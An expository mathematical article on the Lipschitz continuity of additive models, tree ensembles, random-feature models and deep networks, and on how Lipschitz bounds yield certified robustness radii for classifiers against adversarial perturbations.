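# Lipschitz continuity of additive models, tree ensembles, random features and deep networks

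## What Lipschitz continuity says, and the four model classes

A function is Lipschitz continuous when its output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. If the multiple is 5, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.5, from any starting point and in any direction. The German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz first wrote down the condition in 1864, in a study of when Fourier series converge, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026), a tutorial on neural networks with guaranteed robustness. It later became the standard assumption for proving that a differential equation has exactly one solution.

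In machine learning, the function is a trained model that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of a picture or the measurements of a patient, and returns a prediction. Its Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which the prediction never changes by more than L times the change in the input, so it measures how sensitive the prediction is in the worst case. Engineers became interested in it after researchers found that image classifiers can change their answers when someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Statisticians also study it because the slopes of a fitted function indicate which inputs matter.

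### The definition

Take a function $f$ from $\mathbb{R}^d$ to $\mathbb{R}^k$ and choose a norm, that is, a way of measuring length, for the inputs and another for the outputs. The usual family is $\|z\|_p = (\sum_i |z_i|^p)^{1/p}$. It gives Euclidean length at $p=2$, the sum of absolute values at $p=1$ and, in the limit $p=\infty$, the largest absolute value. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, define the Lipschitz constant as

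$$\mathrm{Lip}_{p\to q}(f)=\sup_{x\neq y}\frac{\|f(x)-f(y)\|_q}{\|x-y\|_p},$$

where the supremum is the smallest number that none of the ratios exceeds. The function is Lipschitz continuous when this number is finite. With Euclidean length on both sides, which is the convention where nobody names the norms, the constant is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|_2\le L\,\|x-y\|_2\quad\text{for all }x,y.$$

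A Lipschitz bound is any number proved to be at least as large as the Lipschitz constant. In practice, a bound is often easier to find than the constant.

The choice of norms greatly affects the size of the Lipschitz constant, but not whether it is finite, since any two norms on $\mathbb{R}^d$ agree up to a constant factor. For example, suppose $f$ adds up the 784 pixel values of a 28-by-28 image. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 if we measure the change in the image by the sum of the absolute pixel changes, 28 (the square root of 784) if we use Euclidean length, and 784 if we use the largest single pixel change. Dirksen and colleagues note that the last measure is often the relevant one for images, because an attacker can change every pixel slightly without anyone noticing.

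The definition above is global because $x$ and $y$ range over the whole input space. If they range only over a given neighbourhood of an input, the same formula gives a local constant, which can be far smaller.

### The constant as the largest gradient

For a smooth function of one variable, the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope. With several inputs the gradient $\nabla f$, the vector of partial derivatives, takes the place of the slope, and kinks need some care. Dirksen and colleagues give a version that allows for kinks. If a real-valued $f$ is Lipschitz, then on a convex set

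$$\mathrm{Lip}_p(f)=\sup_x\|\nabla f(x)\|_{p'},\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1{p'}=1,$$

where $x$ runs over the interior points at which the gradient exists. For Euclidean length $p'=2$ as well. By Rademacher's theorem a Lipschitz function has a gradient almost everywhere, meaning outside a set of volume zero, so there are always enough such points.

One half of the proof is immediate. A directional slope at a point is a limit of ratios of the kind in the definition, so no gradient can be longer than the constant. For the other half, walk from $x$ to $y$ in a straight line and add up the slopes on the way:

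$$f(y)-f(x)=\int_0^1\nabla f\big(x+t(y-x)\big)\cdot(y-x)\,dt\;\le\;\sup\|\nabla f\|_2\,\|y-x\|_2 .$$

(If the line runs along a kink, we can shift it slightly and use continuity.) The equality uses the hypothesis that the function is Lipschitz. Every Lipschitz function is the integral of its own slope, but many other functions with a slope almost everywhere are not.

The step activation shows how the gradient formula can fail. Let $H(t)=0$ for $t<0$ and $H(t)=1$ for $t\ge 0$. Its slope is 0 everywhere except at $t=0$, so the largest gradient is 0, and the formula would give a Lipschitz constant of 0, which only constant functions have. But between $-h$ and $0$ the output changes by 1 over a distance $h$. The ratio is 1,000 for $h=0.001$ and grows without limit as $h$ shrinks, so the Lipschitz constant is infinite. The formula can also fail for continuous functions. The Cantor function climbs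 continuously from 0 to 1 but has slope 0 almost everywhere.

The domain's convexity also matters, because the straight line from $x$ to $y$ has to stay inside the domain. Luo (2025) makes this point for differentiable functions in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) proved the corresponding equality for functions with several outputs and kinks. At a kink, they replace the gradient with the limits of the matrices of partial derivatives at nearby smooth points, together with all averages of those limits.

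Software can return the wrong gradient for a function built from pieces with kinks. ReLU, $\max(0,t)$, has a kink at 0, where PyTorch assigns it slope 0. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as $2x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. At $x=0$, PyTorch returns a slope of 2 for this expression, although the true slope is 1 everywhere. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (2020) gives an example with the opposite error, in which almost-everywhere gradients multiply to 0 although the composition is the identity. Such a case arises when one function sends $x$ to the pair $(x,x)$ and a second takes the larger coordinate. The points with equal coordinates have area zero in the plane, so an almost-everywhere gradient of the maximum can take any value there, including zero. Every pair $(x,x)$ is such a point, so if the gradient is set to zero at these points,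 the chain rule gives slope 0 for a function with slope 1.

### Properties that resemble it

**Continuity** is weaker than Lipschitz continuity. The square root is continuous on $[0,1]$ but not Lipschitz, because it rises by $\sqrt h$ from 0 to $h$, and the ratio $\sqrt h/h=1/\sqrt h$ grows without limit as $h$ goes to 0. It does satisfy a Hölder condition, $|f(x)-f(y)|\le M|x-y|^\alpha$, with $M=1$ and $\alpha=\tfrac12$. Brau and colleagues point out that Lipschitz's inequality of 1864 had this more general form. The modern Lipschitz condition is the case $\alpha=1$. The exponent makes a large difference for small changes. With $M=1$ and $\alpha=\tfrac12$, an input change of 0.0001 may change the output by 0.01, a hundred times as much.

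Boundedness and Lipschitz continuity do not imply each other. The step activation takes values only between 0 and 1, but its Lipschitz constant is infinite because it jumps. The function $f(x)=x$ is unbounded and has Lipschitz constant 1.

A small second derivative does not imply a small first derivative. The line $f(x)=1000x$ has second derivative 0 but Lipschitz constant 1,000. This matters for additive models fitted with a curvature penalty, because the penalty is zero for such a line.

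The function $x^2$ is locally Lipschitz but not globally Lipschitz. Since $|x^2-y^2|=|x+y|\,|x-y|$, its Lipschitz constant on the interval $[-R,R]$ is $2R$. This is finite for every $R$ but grows without bound as $R$ increases, so $x^2$ is Lipschitz near every input but not on the whole real line. Every continuously differentiable function is locally Lipschitz, so the local property is easy to satisfy. If a model's inputs always lie in a fixed box, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, a constant valid on that box may be enough, but any statement of the constant has to specify the box.

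It is also easy to confuse Lipschitz continuity in a model's input with Lipschitz continuity in its parameters. A model $f(x;\theta)$ depends on both its input $x$ and its parameters $\theta$, the numbers set by training. For example, $f(x;\beta)=\beta H(x)$ is a step of height $\beta$. As a function of $\beta$, it has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, because changing the height by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1 or not at all, but as a function of $x$, its constant is infinite whenever $\beta\neq0$. Results about how smoothly a model's output varies with its parameters are common in the theory of training, but they are no evidence about how it varies with the input.

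A classifier's *label* is never Lipschitz on a connected input space unless every input gets the same label. Brau and colleagues explain that the label jumps at the boundary between two classes, while Lipschitz functions are continuous. People who call a classifier Lipschitz mean that its score function is Lipschitz. This function assigns a number to each class, and the label is the class with the highest number.

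### Sums, multiples and compositions

Three rules do most of the work in proofs about models. Write $L_f$ and $L_g$ for the constants of $f$ and $g$, both finite.

For a sum, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|(f+g)(x)-(f+g)(y)\|\le\|f(x)-f(y)\|+\|g(x)-g(y)\|\le(L_f+L_g)\|x-y\|.$$

For a multiple by a number $a$, $\|af(x)-af(y)\|=|a|\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|$, so the constant of $af$ is exactly $|a|L_f$. For a composition, apply the inequality for $g$ and then the one for $f$:

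$$\|g(f(x))-g(f(y))\|\le L_g\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le L_gL_f\|x-y\|.$$

Luo proves the rules for sums and compositions in much this way, along with one for stacking. Stacking the outputs of $f$ and $g$ into one longer vector gives a function whose Euclidean Lipschitz constant is at most $\sqrt{L_f^2+L_g^2}$.

The rules for sums and compositions give upper bounds that can be loose. The functions $x$ and $-x$ each have constant 1, so the sum rule gives a bound of 2, but their sum is identically 0. Similarly, the map $x \mapsto (x,0)$ has constant 1 and the map $(u,v) \mapsto 100v$ has constant 100, so the composition rule gives a bound of 100. Applying the first map and then the second always gives 0, because the second depends only on $v$, which the first sets to 0. This looseness accumulates when there are many layers.

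If one of the pieces is not Lipschitz, the rules give no finite bound, however small the other factors are. The whole may still be Lipschitz. For example, neither the square root nor squaring is Lipschitz on the non-negative numbers, but applying one after the other returns $x$. To show that a model is not Lipschitz, one has to find inputs between which its output jumps or steepens without limit.

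People most often apply these rules to linear maps. The Euclidean constant of $x\mapsto Wx$ is the greatest factor by which the matrix $W$ stretches any vector. This factor is the largest singular value of $W$, also called its spectral norm. Adding a fixed vector $b$ to the output does not change the constant, because $b$ cancels in the difference between any two outputs.

### The four model classes

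Suppose the task is to predict the rent of a flat from its floor area, its distance from the city centre and its age. The data are past examples, each a vector $x$ of inputs with a known answer $y$, and fitting a model means choosing its parameters so that $f(x)$ comes close to $y$ on them. Deng, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Uncertainty-aware Nonlinear Variable Selection with Theoretical Guarantees*, write a range of models for such tasks in one form,

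$$f(x)=\beta_1\phi_1(x)+\dots+\beta_D\phi_D(x),$$

in which the features $\phi_k$ turn the raw inputs into new quantities and the readout weights $\beta_k$ combine them into the output. The classes differ in what the features are and in who or what chooses them.

A **generalized additive model** gives each input its own curve and adds the curves up:

$$f(x)=\mu+\sum_{j=1}^d f_j(x_j).$$

The rent would be a base amount plus a curve in floor area, a curve in distance and a curve in age. *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (2026), which credits the model to Hastie and Tibshirani's work of 1986, calls this its simplest form. In the generalized version the sum passes through a further fixed function, for instance one that turns it into a probability. In practice each curve is usually a spline, a weighted sum of simple bump-like or polynomial pieces. With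 enough pieces a spline can chase every wiggle in the data, so statisticians add a smoothness penalty to the cost of fitting:

$$\sum_i\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2+\sum_j\lambda_j\int f_j''(t)^2\,dt .$$

The integral measures how much the curve bends, and $\lambda_j$ sets how heavily bending is penalized. *Method* (2025), an introduction to these models for livestock scientists, explains that the square is needed because curves bend both upwards and downwards, and the two would otherwise cancel.

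A **decision tree** asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one input with a threshold, and returns a fixed number for each possible run of answers. Deng and colleagues give a small example with two inputs. The tree first splits at $x_2=2.3$ and then, above that value, at $x_1=7.1$. This cuts the plane into three rectangular cells, or leaves, and

$$f(x)=\beta_1\mathbb 1(x_2\le2.3)+\beta_2\mathbb 1(x_2>2.3,\,x_1\le7.1)+\beta_3\mathbb 1(x_2>2.3,\,x_1>7.1),$$

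where $\mathbb 1$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. At any input exactly one term is switched on. A **tree ensemble** is a weighted sum of many trees, $f(x)=\sum_m\alpha_mh_m(x)$. In a random forest the trees $h_m$ grow separately, with some randomness in how each chooses its splits, and the weights are all $1/M$ for $M$ trees. In boosting each new tree fits the errors that the earlier ones left over. Either way the prediction is constant on each of a large number of boxes.

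**Random features** take a shortcut. One draws a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ at random, never changes them again, and computes

$$\phi(x)=\sqrt2\,\sigma(W^\top x+b),\qquad f(x)=\phi(x)^\top\beta .$$

Here $\sigma$ is an activation, a fixed function of one variable applied to each entry separately. Training chooses only the readout weights $\beta$, so it is no harder than ordinary linear regression. In the classic version, $\sigma$ is the cosine, the entries of $W$ are drawn from a normal distribution, and the entries of $b$ are drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and $2\pi$. With enough such features and suitable scaling, the model approximates a method that needs much more computation because it compares each new input with every training example, giving more weight to the near ones.

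A **deep neural network** passes the input through several layers of the same shape,

$$f(x)=\beta^\top g_L\big(g_{L-1}(\cdots g_1(x))\big),\qquad g_l(z)=\sigma(W_l^\top z+b_l),$$

and training chooses all the $W_l$ and $b_l$ along with $\beta$. ReLU is a common choice of $\sigma$. A random-feature model is thus a network with a single hidden layer whose hidden weights stay as chance left them. Networks built from ReLU layers are Lipschitz because they are compositions of Lipschitz functions, as *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) states. Not every modern layer is so well behaved: self-attention, the central operation of large language models, is locally but not globally Lipschitz, according to Luo.

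### Where the four arguments stand side by side

Appendix E.1 of the paper by Deng and colleagues brings together the reasons for thinking these models are Lipschitz. Those reasons usually appear in a separate literature for each class.

| Model class | Argument in Appendix E.1 | How it fares |
|---|---|---|
| Additive models | The smoothness penalty limits the second derivative of each curve and, on a bounded range, the first derivative with it | Needs a further premise, since straight lines escape the penalty |
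| Tree ensembles | A tree is a network with step activations and bounded hidden weights | Fails, since the step activation has an infinite constant |
| Random features | The random hidden weights are bounded with high probability, or with certainty after truncation | Holds for Lipschitz activations, though the readout weights also enter the constant |
| Deep networks | Every layer is Lipschitz, so their composition is too | Holds for standard layers; how large the constant is remains open |

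The paper is not about robustness. Its subject is variable selection, the problem of deciding which of many measured inputs a response really depends on. Adversarial attacks come up in its statement of societal impacts, as a possible misuse. Deng and colleagues score input $j$ by its average squared slope,

$$\Psi_j(f)=\int\Big|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x)\Big|^2dP(x),$$

where $P$ is the distribution of the inputs. An input that the function ignores scores 0. The attraction of the score is that it means the same thing for every model class, so that an analyst can compare a random forest with an additive model. They tried it on 240 combinations of data source, function used to generate the responses, sample size and number of inputs, with random forests, random-feature models and additive models. No class won everywhere. The forests, with their steps smoothed so that slopes exist, were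 generally strongest with small samples and many inputs. Additive models could beat them on large samples with many categorical inputs.

Their first theorem concerns what happens as the data grow. If the fitted function closes in on the true function $f_0$ at some rate, the scores close in on the true scores at least as fast. For this they need differentiation to be a bounded operator on the model space, meaning that one number $C$ satisfies

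$$\int\Big|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\Big|^2\le C\int|f|^2\quad\text{for every }f\text{ in the space}.$$

Two functions can be close in value but far apart in slope. The condition, applied to the difference $f-f_0$, rules this out. Appendix E.1 begins by stating that a differentiable, Lipschitz $f$ guarantees the condition, which is why the four arguments follow.

The opening step has a separate gap, regardless of the four arguments. A Lipschitz bound limits slope in absolute terms, whereas the operator condition limits it relative to the size of the function, and neither implies the other. Consider $f_\varepsilon(x)=\varepsilon\sin(x/\varepsilon)$. Its slope is $\cos(x/\varepsilon)$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 for every $\varepsilon$. On the interval from 0 to $2\pi$, with $1/\varepsilon$ a whole number, the integral of the squared slope is $\pi$ and the integral of the squared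 function is $\pi\varepsilon^2$. The condition therefore requires $C\ge1/\varepsilon^2$, which is 10,000 at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so no single $C$ works for the whole family. Conversely, the functions $a\sin x$ satisfy the condition with $C=1$ for every $a$, but their Lipschitz constants $|a|$ can be arbitrarily large.

For a fixed, finite list of continuously differentiable features on a closed and bounded domain, some $C$ exists because every linear map on a finite-dimensional space is bounded. But $C$ may have to grow as features are added. With the features $\sin x,\sin 2x,\dots,\sin mx$ on the same interval, the smallest possible $C$ is $m^2$. In their experiments, Deng and colleagues let the number of random features grow with the sample size $n$, as $\sqrt n\log n$, while the proof of the theorem treats $C$ as fixed.

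## How a Lipschitz bound becomes a guarantee of robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In the best-known example, an image classifier mistakes a photograph of a panda for a gibbon after researchers add noise too faint to see. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, also list physical versions, such as eyeglasses that fool face recognition and patches that make a car's vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit. These inputs rarely occur by chance, but Brau and colleagues point out that computing them takes little effort.

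A model that withstands known attacks may still fail against a new one, and researchers have kept finding better attacks. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) reports that many of the defences accepted at one leading conference in 2018 were broken soon after the acceptances came out. A Lipschitz bound avoids this problem because it limits the effect of every small change to the input, including changes that nobody has thought of.

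### The margin certificate

Let $F(x)$ be the vector of scores that a classifier gives to its classes, let $c$ be the class with the highest score, and let $L$ be a Lipschitz bound for $F$ in Euclidean length. Pick any rival class $j$. A change $\delta$ in the input can put $j$ ahead of $c$ only if the gap $F_c-F_j$ falls to zero. The gap moves by at most

$$\big|(F_c-F_j)(x+\delta)-(F_c-F_j)(x)\big|\;\le\;\sqrt2\,\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

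The second inequality is the definition of a Lipschitz bound. The first is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: the gap is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has $1$ in position $c$, $-1$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and that vector has length $\sqrt2$. At the start every gap is at least as large as the margin $m(x)$, the difference between the highest score and the second highest. So no rival can catch up as long as

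$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is a certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the result in this form.

Suppose the two highest scores are 2.0 and 0.6 and $L=1$. The margin is 1.4 and the certified radius is $1.4/\sqrt2\approx0.99$. The smallest change to the scores that closes this margin lowers the first by 0.7 and raises the second by 0.7, making both 1.3. This moves the score vector by $\sqrt{0.7^2+0.7^2}\approx0.99$, and since $L=1$, an attacker must move the input at least as far.

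For other norms only the factor $\sqrt2$ changes. If $L$ bounds the change in the scores when both inputs and outputs are measured in the $p$-norm, the certified radius is

$$\frac{m(x)}{2^{\,1-1/p}\,L},$$

as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a survey, shows by putting Hölder's inequality in place of Cauchy–Schwarz. The factor is 1 for sums of absolute values, $\sqrt2$ for Euclidean length and 2 for the largest single change. With $L=1$ throughout, the example would have radii of 1.4, 0.99 and 0.7. In a real model $L$ also depends on the norm, often much more than this factor does.

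A Euclidean certificate converts into one for the largest pixel change, but the conversion is lossy. If each of 784 pixels changes by at most $t$, the image moves by at most $28t$, so a Euclidean radius of 0.99 covers changes of up to 0.035 per pixel. Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median Euclidean radius of 1.02 on small images of digits, which converts to 0.036 per pixel. A method designed for the per-pixel norm, which needs more computation, had certified 0.1 per pixel for more than 94% of examples with the same network.

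The radius also depends on which quantities we bound. If we only have a separate bound $K_i$ for each score, the gap closes at a rate of at most $K_c+K_j$, and with both equal to 1 the example's radius drops to 0.7. A direct bound on the difference $F_c-F_j$ is better because whatever the two scores have in common cancels. For example, suppose $F_1(x)=101x$ and $F_2(x)=100x$, and consider the point $x=1$. The scores are steep and the margin is only 1, so the formula with $\sqrt2$ gives a radius of about 0.005. The difference is $x$, which has Lipschitz constant 1, so the direct bound gives a radius of 1, the exact distance to the tie at $x=0$.

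### One constant for every input, or one for each

With a global bound, the hard calculation happens once, before anyone uses the model. After that, certifying a prediction requires only one forward pass (an ordinary evaluation of the model), which produces the scores, and then a subtraction and a division to get the certified radius.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, use this to build a classifier that declines to answer when it cannot guarantee its answer. They choose a distance $\varepsilon$ and add an extra score,

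$$F_\perp(x)=\max_{j\neq c}\big\{F_j(x)+(K_c+K_j)\,\varepsilon\big\},$$

which is the strongest rival's score with a head start equal to the most the gap could shrink within $\varepsilon$. If $F_\perp$ comes out on top, the classifier abstains. With scores 2.0 and 0.6 and both $K$ equal to 1, the extra score is 1.6 at $\varepsilon=0.5$, so the classifier answers. At $\varepsilon=0.8$ it is 2.2 and the classifier abstains. No classifier that uses more than one label can be robust at every input, because some inputs lie right next to a boundary. Abstention gets round this. Any two inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other receive the same label unless the classifier abstains on at least one of them, provided it uses $\varepsilon/2$ in the formula. This holds for all inputs, including those that no one has tested.

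A local bound can give a larger radius, but the certified radius cannot extend beyond the neighbourhood in which the bound holds. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, therefore take the smaller of two numbers and then choose the neighbourhood that makes the result largest:

$$\max_{R>0}\;\min\Big\{R,\;\min_{j\neq c}\frac{F_c(x)-F_j(x)}{L_{cj}(x,R)}\Big\},$$

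where $L_{cj}(x,R)$ bounds the slope of $F_c-F_j$ within distance $R$ of $x$.

For example, suppose the sign of a single score $g(x)=x^2-1$ decides between two classes, so the radius is $|g(x)|/L$ with no factor of $\sqrt2$. There is no global certificate, because $x^2$ has no global Lipschitz constant. At $x=2$ the score is 3, and within distance $R$ the slope is at most $4+2R$. The certified radius is therefore the smaller of $R$ and $3/(4+2R)$, which is largest when the two are equal, at about 0.58. The true distance to the nearest boundary, at $x=1$, is 1.

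A local bound must be calculated separately for each input. Leino and colleagues note that the memory needed therefore grows with the number of inputs processed together. Hein and Andriushchenko found local bounds up to 8 times smaller than the global ones. Muthukumar and Sulam (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Sparse Local Lipschitz Predictors*, worked out which hidden units of a network must stay switched off near a given input and left them out of the calculation, which typically gained them a factor of 2 to 3.

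### Other defences

Adversarial training adds attacked examples to the training data. This often makes a model harder to fool, but it doesn't guarantee robustness, because the attacks used in training may not be the worst ones. Verification uses a solver to try to prove that no change within a given distance alters a finished model's predicted class. A complete verifier can always settle the question in principle, but the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Mangal and colleagues cite leading verifiers that could need five minutes per image to settle up to 80% of cases on a small network. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the input many times and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. It works with almost any model, but the guarantee holds only with high probability, and each certificate takes so many evaluations that researchers usually test the method on 1% of the ImageNet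 validation images. In *Position*, a critique of certified defences, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) say that global Lipschitz methods can be ten times faster than smoothing but suit fewer kinds of network and often certify smaller radii.

Smoothing turns out to be a Lipschitz method too. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of the vote for the two leading classes under Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\Psi^{-1}$ be the inverse of the normal distribution function. Brau and colleagues recall that $\Psi^{-1}$ of a class's vote share, as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, whatever the underlying model. The difference between two such scores then has a constant of at most $2/\sigma$, and dividing the margin by it gives

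$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A)-\Psi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

the standard radius for smoothing. With $\sigma=0.5$ and votes of 90% and 10% it is about 0.64. The noise alone makes the smoothed scores Lipschitz, so even a model that jumps, such as a decision tree, can have a smoothed version with a certificate.

### Does a small constant mean a robust model?

A smaller Lipschitz constant does not by itself make a network more robust. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022) show this in *Pay attention to your loss* by taking any network $g$ with Lipschitz constant $L>0$ and dividing all its scores by $L$. The new network has constant 1, but the order of the scores is unchanged, so every input keeps its label. The two networks therefore have the same accuracy and the same adversarial examples. Dirksen and colleagues write that networks with smaller Lipschitz constants "are expected to be more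 robust against adversarial attacks", which cannot be right as a statement about the constant alone.

The certificate is consistent with this, since the margin scales by the same factor as the constant. Multiplying the scores in the earlier example by 100 gives 200 and 60, with $L=100$, and leaves the radius at 0.99. The radius depends only on the ratio of margin to constant, so we can't judge robustness from a constant quoted without the margins.

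A large margin on its own is equally uninformative. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 reduces it to zero. The network's scores must therefore have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 100. A network built to have a constant of at most 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, with a margin of only 0.34.

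Engineers constrain the Lipschitz constant during training, even though rescaling the network afterwards could achieve the same bound, because the constraint changes how the network can reduce its loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, falls as the margins on correctly classified examples grow, and an unconstrained network can enlarge its margins by scaling up its weights. Béthune and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant must go to infinity if training drives this loss to zero. When the constant is fixed, the network cannot enlarge its margins by scaling, and a larger margin at an example requires a boundary that is further away.

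The converse also fails, because a model can be robust at every data point and still have a huge Lipschitz constant. Suppose all examples of one class lie at $x\le-1$ and all examples of the other at $x\ge1$, and let the score be $1000x$, cut off at $-1$ and $1$. The only decision boundary is at 0, so every example is at least 1 away from it. But the score has slope 1,000 between $-0.001$ and $0.001$, so the global certificate at $x=1$ is only $1/1000$. Rescaling does not help, because it changes the score and the constant by the same factor. A local bound gives a radius of 0.999 at $x=1$, because the score is flat from $0.001$ upwards.

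If we replace the steep stretch with a jump from $-1$ to $1$, the Lipschitz constant becomes infinite, but the classifier is exactly as robust as before. Tree ensembles may therefore be robust even though they are not Lipschitz, but a Lipschitz bound cannot guarantee it.

### Criticisms of the global constant, and the replies

Hein and Andriushchenko generalized the steep-stretch example into an objection to global constants. They argued that the ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them. The sharp transitions determine its global constant even though no data lie there, so the global certificate is far too small. They concluded from their eightfold gain that the global approach was too rough to be useful. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023), which trains networks with global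 constants, acknowledges that these can be conservative.

A different classifier can make the same decisions without the sharp transitions. In the example, the score $x$ cut off at $-1$ and $1$ has constant 1, and its global certificate at $x=1$ is 1. Leino and colleagues prove that if local constants certify a classifier with radius $\varepsilon$ at every point in a finite set, then another classifier gives those points the same labels, and its global constant certifies them with the same radius.

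The proof begins by noting that two points with different labels must be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, since otherwise their midpoint would lie within $\varepsilon$ of both and would need two labels. Each location in the input space is then given the label of its nearest point, so the boundary between differently labelled regions is more than $\varepsilon$ from every point. The new score is the distance to this boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Its slope is 1 wherever the slope exists, so the local and global Lipschitz constants agree, and its absolute value exceeds $\varepsilon$ at every point.

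*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) had proved a similar result and applied it to two image datasets. If differently labelled examples are more than $c$ apart, some function with Lipschitz constant at most $2/c$ classifies them all correctly and withstands any change smaller than $c/2$. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, 95% of the examples are at least 4.06 from the nearest example of another class, so a robustness radius of about 2.03 is possible for them. For CIFAR-10 the figures are 4.58 and 2.29.

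Both results prove that a suitable function exists. Huster and colleagues expect their function to do poorly on new data because it only measures distances to stored examples, and Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find theirs. The theorems refute the claim that a global constant is inherently too crude, but they don't show how much of the possible radius a real network can achieve.

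Huster and colleagues mainly criticize how the Lipschitz constant is usually calculated, rather than the constant itself. The usual method is the product bound, which multiplies the constants of the layers. Their example is $|x|$, which has constant 1 and which a small network can compute as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. In the largest-change norm, the first layer has constant 1 and the second has constant 2, so the product bound is 2. They prove that no ReLU network for $|x|$ has a smaller product bound in this norm, and that the bound is even looser for functions that change direction more often. Training methods that penalize the product bound therefore also penalize useful functions whose true constant is small.

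Measurements by Tsuzuku and colleagues help to separate the two objections. For an ordinary network for small images, they compared the smallest successful attack they could find with three certificates: the one from their computed global bound, the one the true global constant would give, and the one from the local constant.

| Step | Ordinary network | Trained for large certificates |
|---|---|---|
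| Computed bound to global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global constant to local constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Local constant to smallest attack found | 1.82 | 1.15 |

Each number is the factor by which the radius grows at that step. The constants were estimated from the steepest gradients found and may be too low, so the first factor may be overstated. Even so, nearly all of the loss in radius for the ordinary network came from the looseness of the calculated bound, as Huster and colleagues had argued, and very little came from using a global constant instead of a local one. Hein and Andriushchenko had compared their local bounds with a calculated global bound, so part of their eightfold gain may also reflect this looseness. Training then removed most of the slack, and the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, above the 0.97 at which attacks typically succeeded against the ordinary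 network.

Béthune and colleagues answer a related complaint, that Lipschitz networks are less expressive, and quote Huster and colleagues as a source of it. They argue that the constraint rules out no decision boundary, since every network can be rescaled to have constant 1. This does not fully answer Huster and colleagues, because a product bound that is 40 times a network's true constant is still 40 times too large after rescaling. Their experiment is more relevant. They built a network from layers that each have constant at most 1, so that its product bound is also at most 1, and it learned random labels for the CIFAR-100 images with 99.96% accuracy. Such a network can therefore represent very intricate decision boundaries. But fitting random labels does not require large margins, so the experiment tests accuracy and not the size of the certificates.

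### What the guarantee leaves out

A certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which is certified everywhere but useless. They also argue that a certificate does not show whether someone has tampered with an input. An attacker who moves an image far enough across the decision boundary can reach a point where the wrong label has a large certified radius.

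Mangal and colleagues prove that an input with a certificate of radius $\varepsilon$ is not an adversarial example. This is compatible with the position of Cullen and colleagues because the two papers make different assumptions. Mangal and colleagues assume that the attacker can move an input by at most $\varepsilon$, and they count an input as adversarial only if its label differs from the one the model gave to the original. The original then lies within the certified radius of the altered version, so both have the same label and the attack fails. Cullen and colleagues compare the label with the truth and do not assume that the attacker keeps to this limit. In practice, the guarantee holds only if the attacker does, and nothing in the model enforces that.

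Certificates can help an attacker. They indicate how far an input might be from the nearest decision boundary, so Cullen and colleagues advise showing them only to trusted users. Mangal and colleagues note that if a system abstains whenever it cannot certify an answer, an attacker can make it less useful by perturbing inputs so that it abstains.

The choice of norm also limits the guarantee. In a 28-by-28 image of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting the stripes sideways by one pixel switches all 784 pixels between 0 and 1. A person would hardly notice the shift, but it moves the image a Euclidean distance of 28, so a certified radius of 1 or 2 does not cover it. Rotations cause the same problem. Large radii are not always desirable, because a change that turns one digit into another should change the label.

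Mangal and colleagues defend norm-based certificates as a minimum requirement because a model that fails under invisible noise is unfit for critical uses, even if it withstands other changes. They also doubt that anyone can define similarity of meaning precisely enough to prove theorems about it. If a second model judged whether two images mean the same, an attacker could try to fool both models at once. There are workable substitutes for particular kinds of change. For example, one can describe a rotation by its angle and certify a range of angles. For text, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* describes a classifier whose Lipschitz constant is defined in terms of edit distance, the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, so its certified radius is a number of edits.

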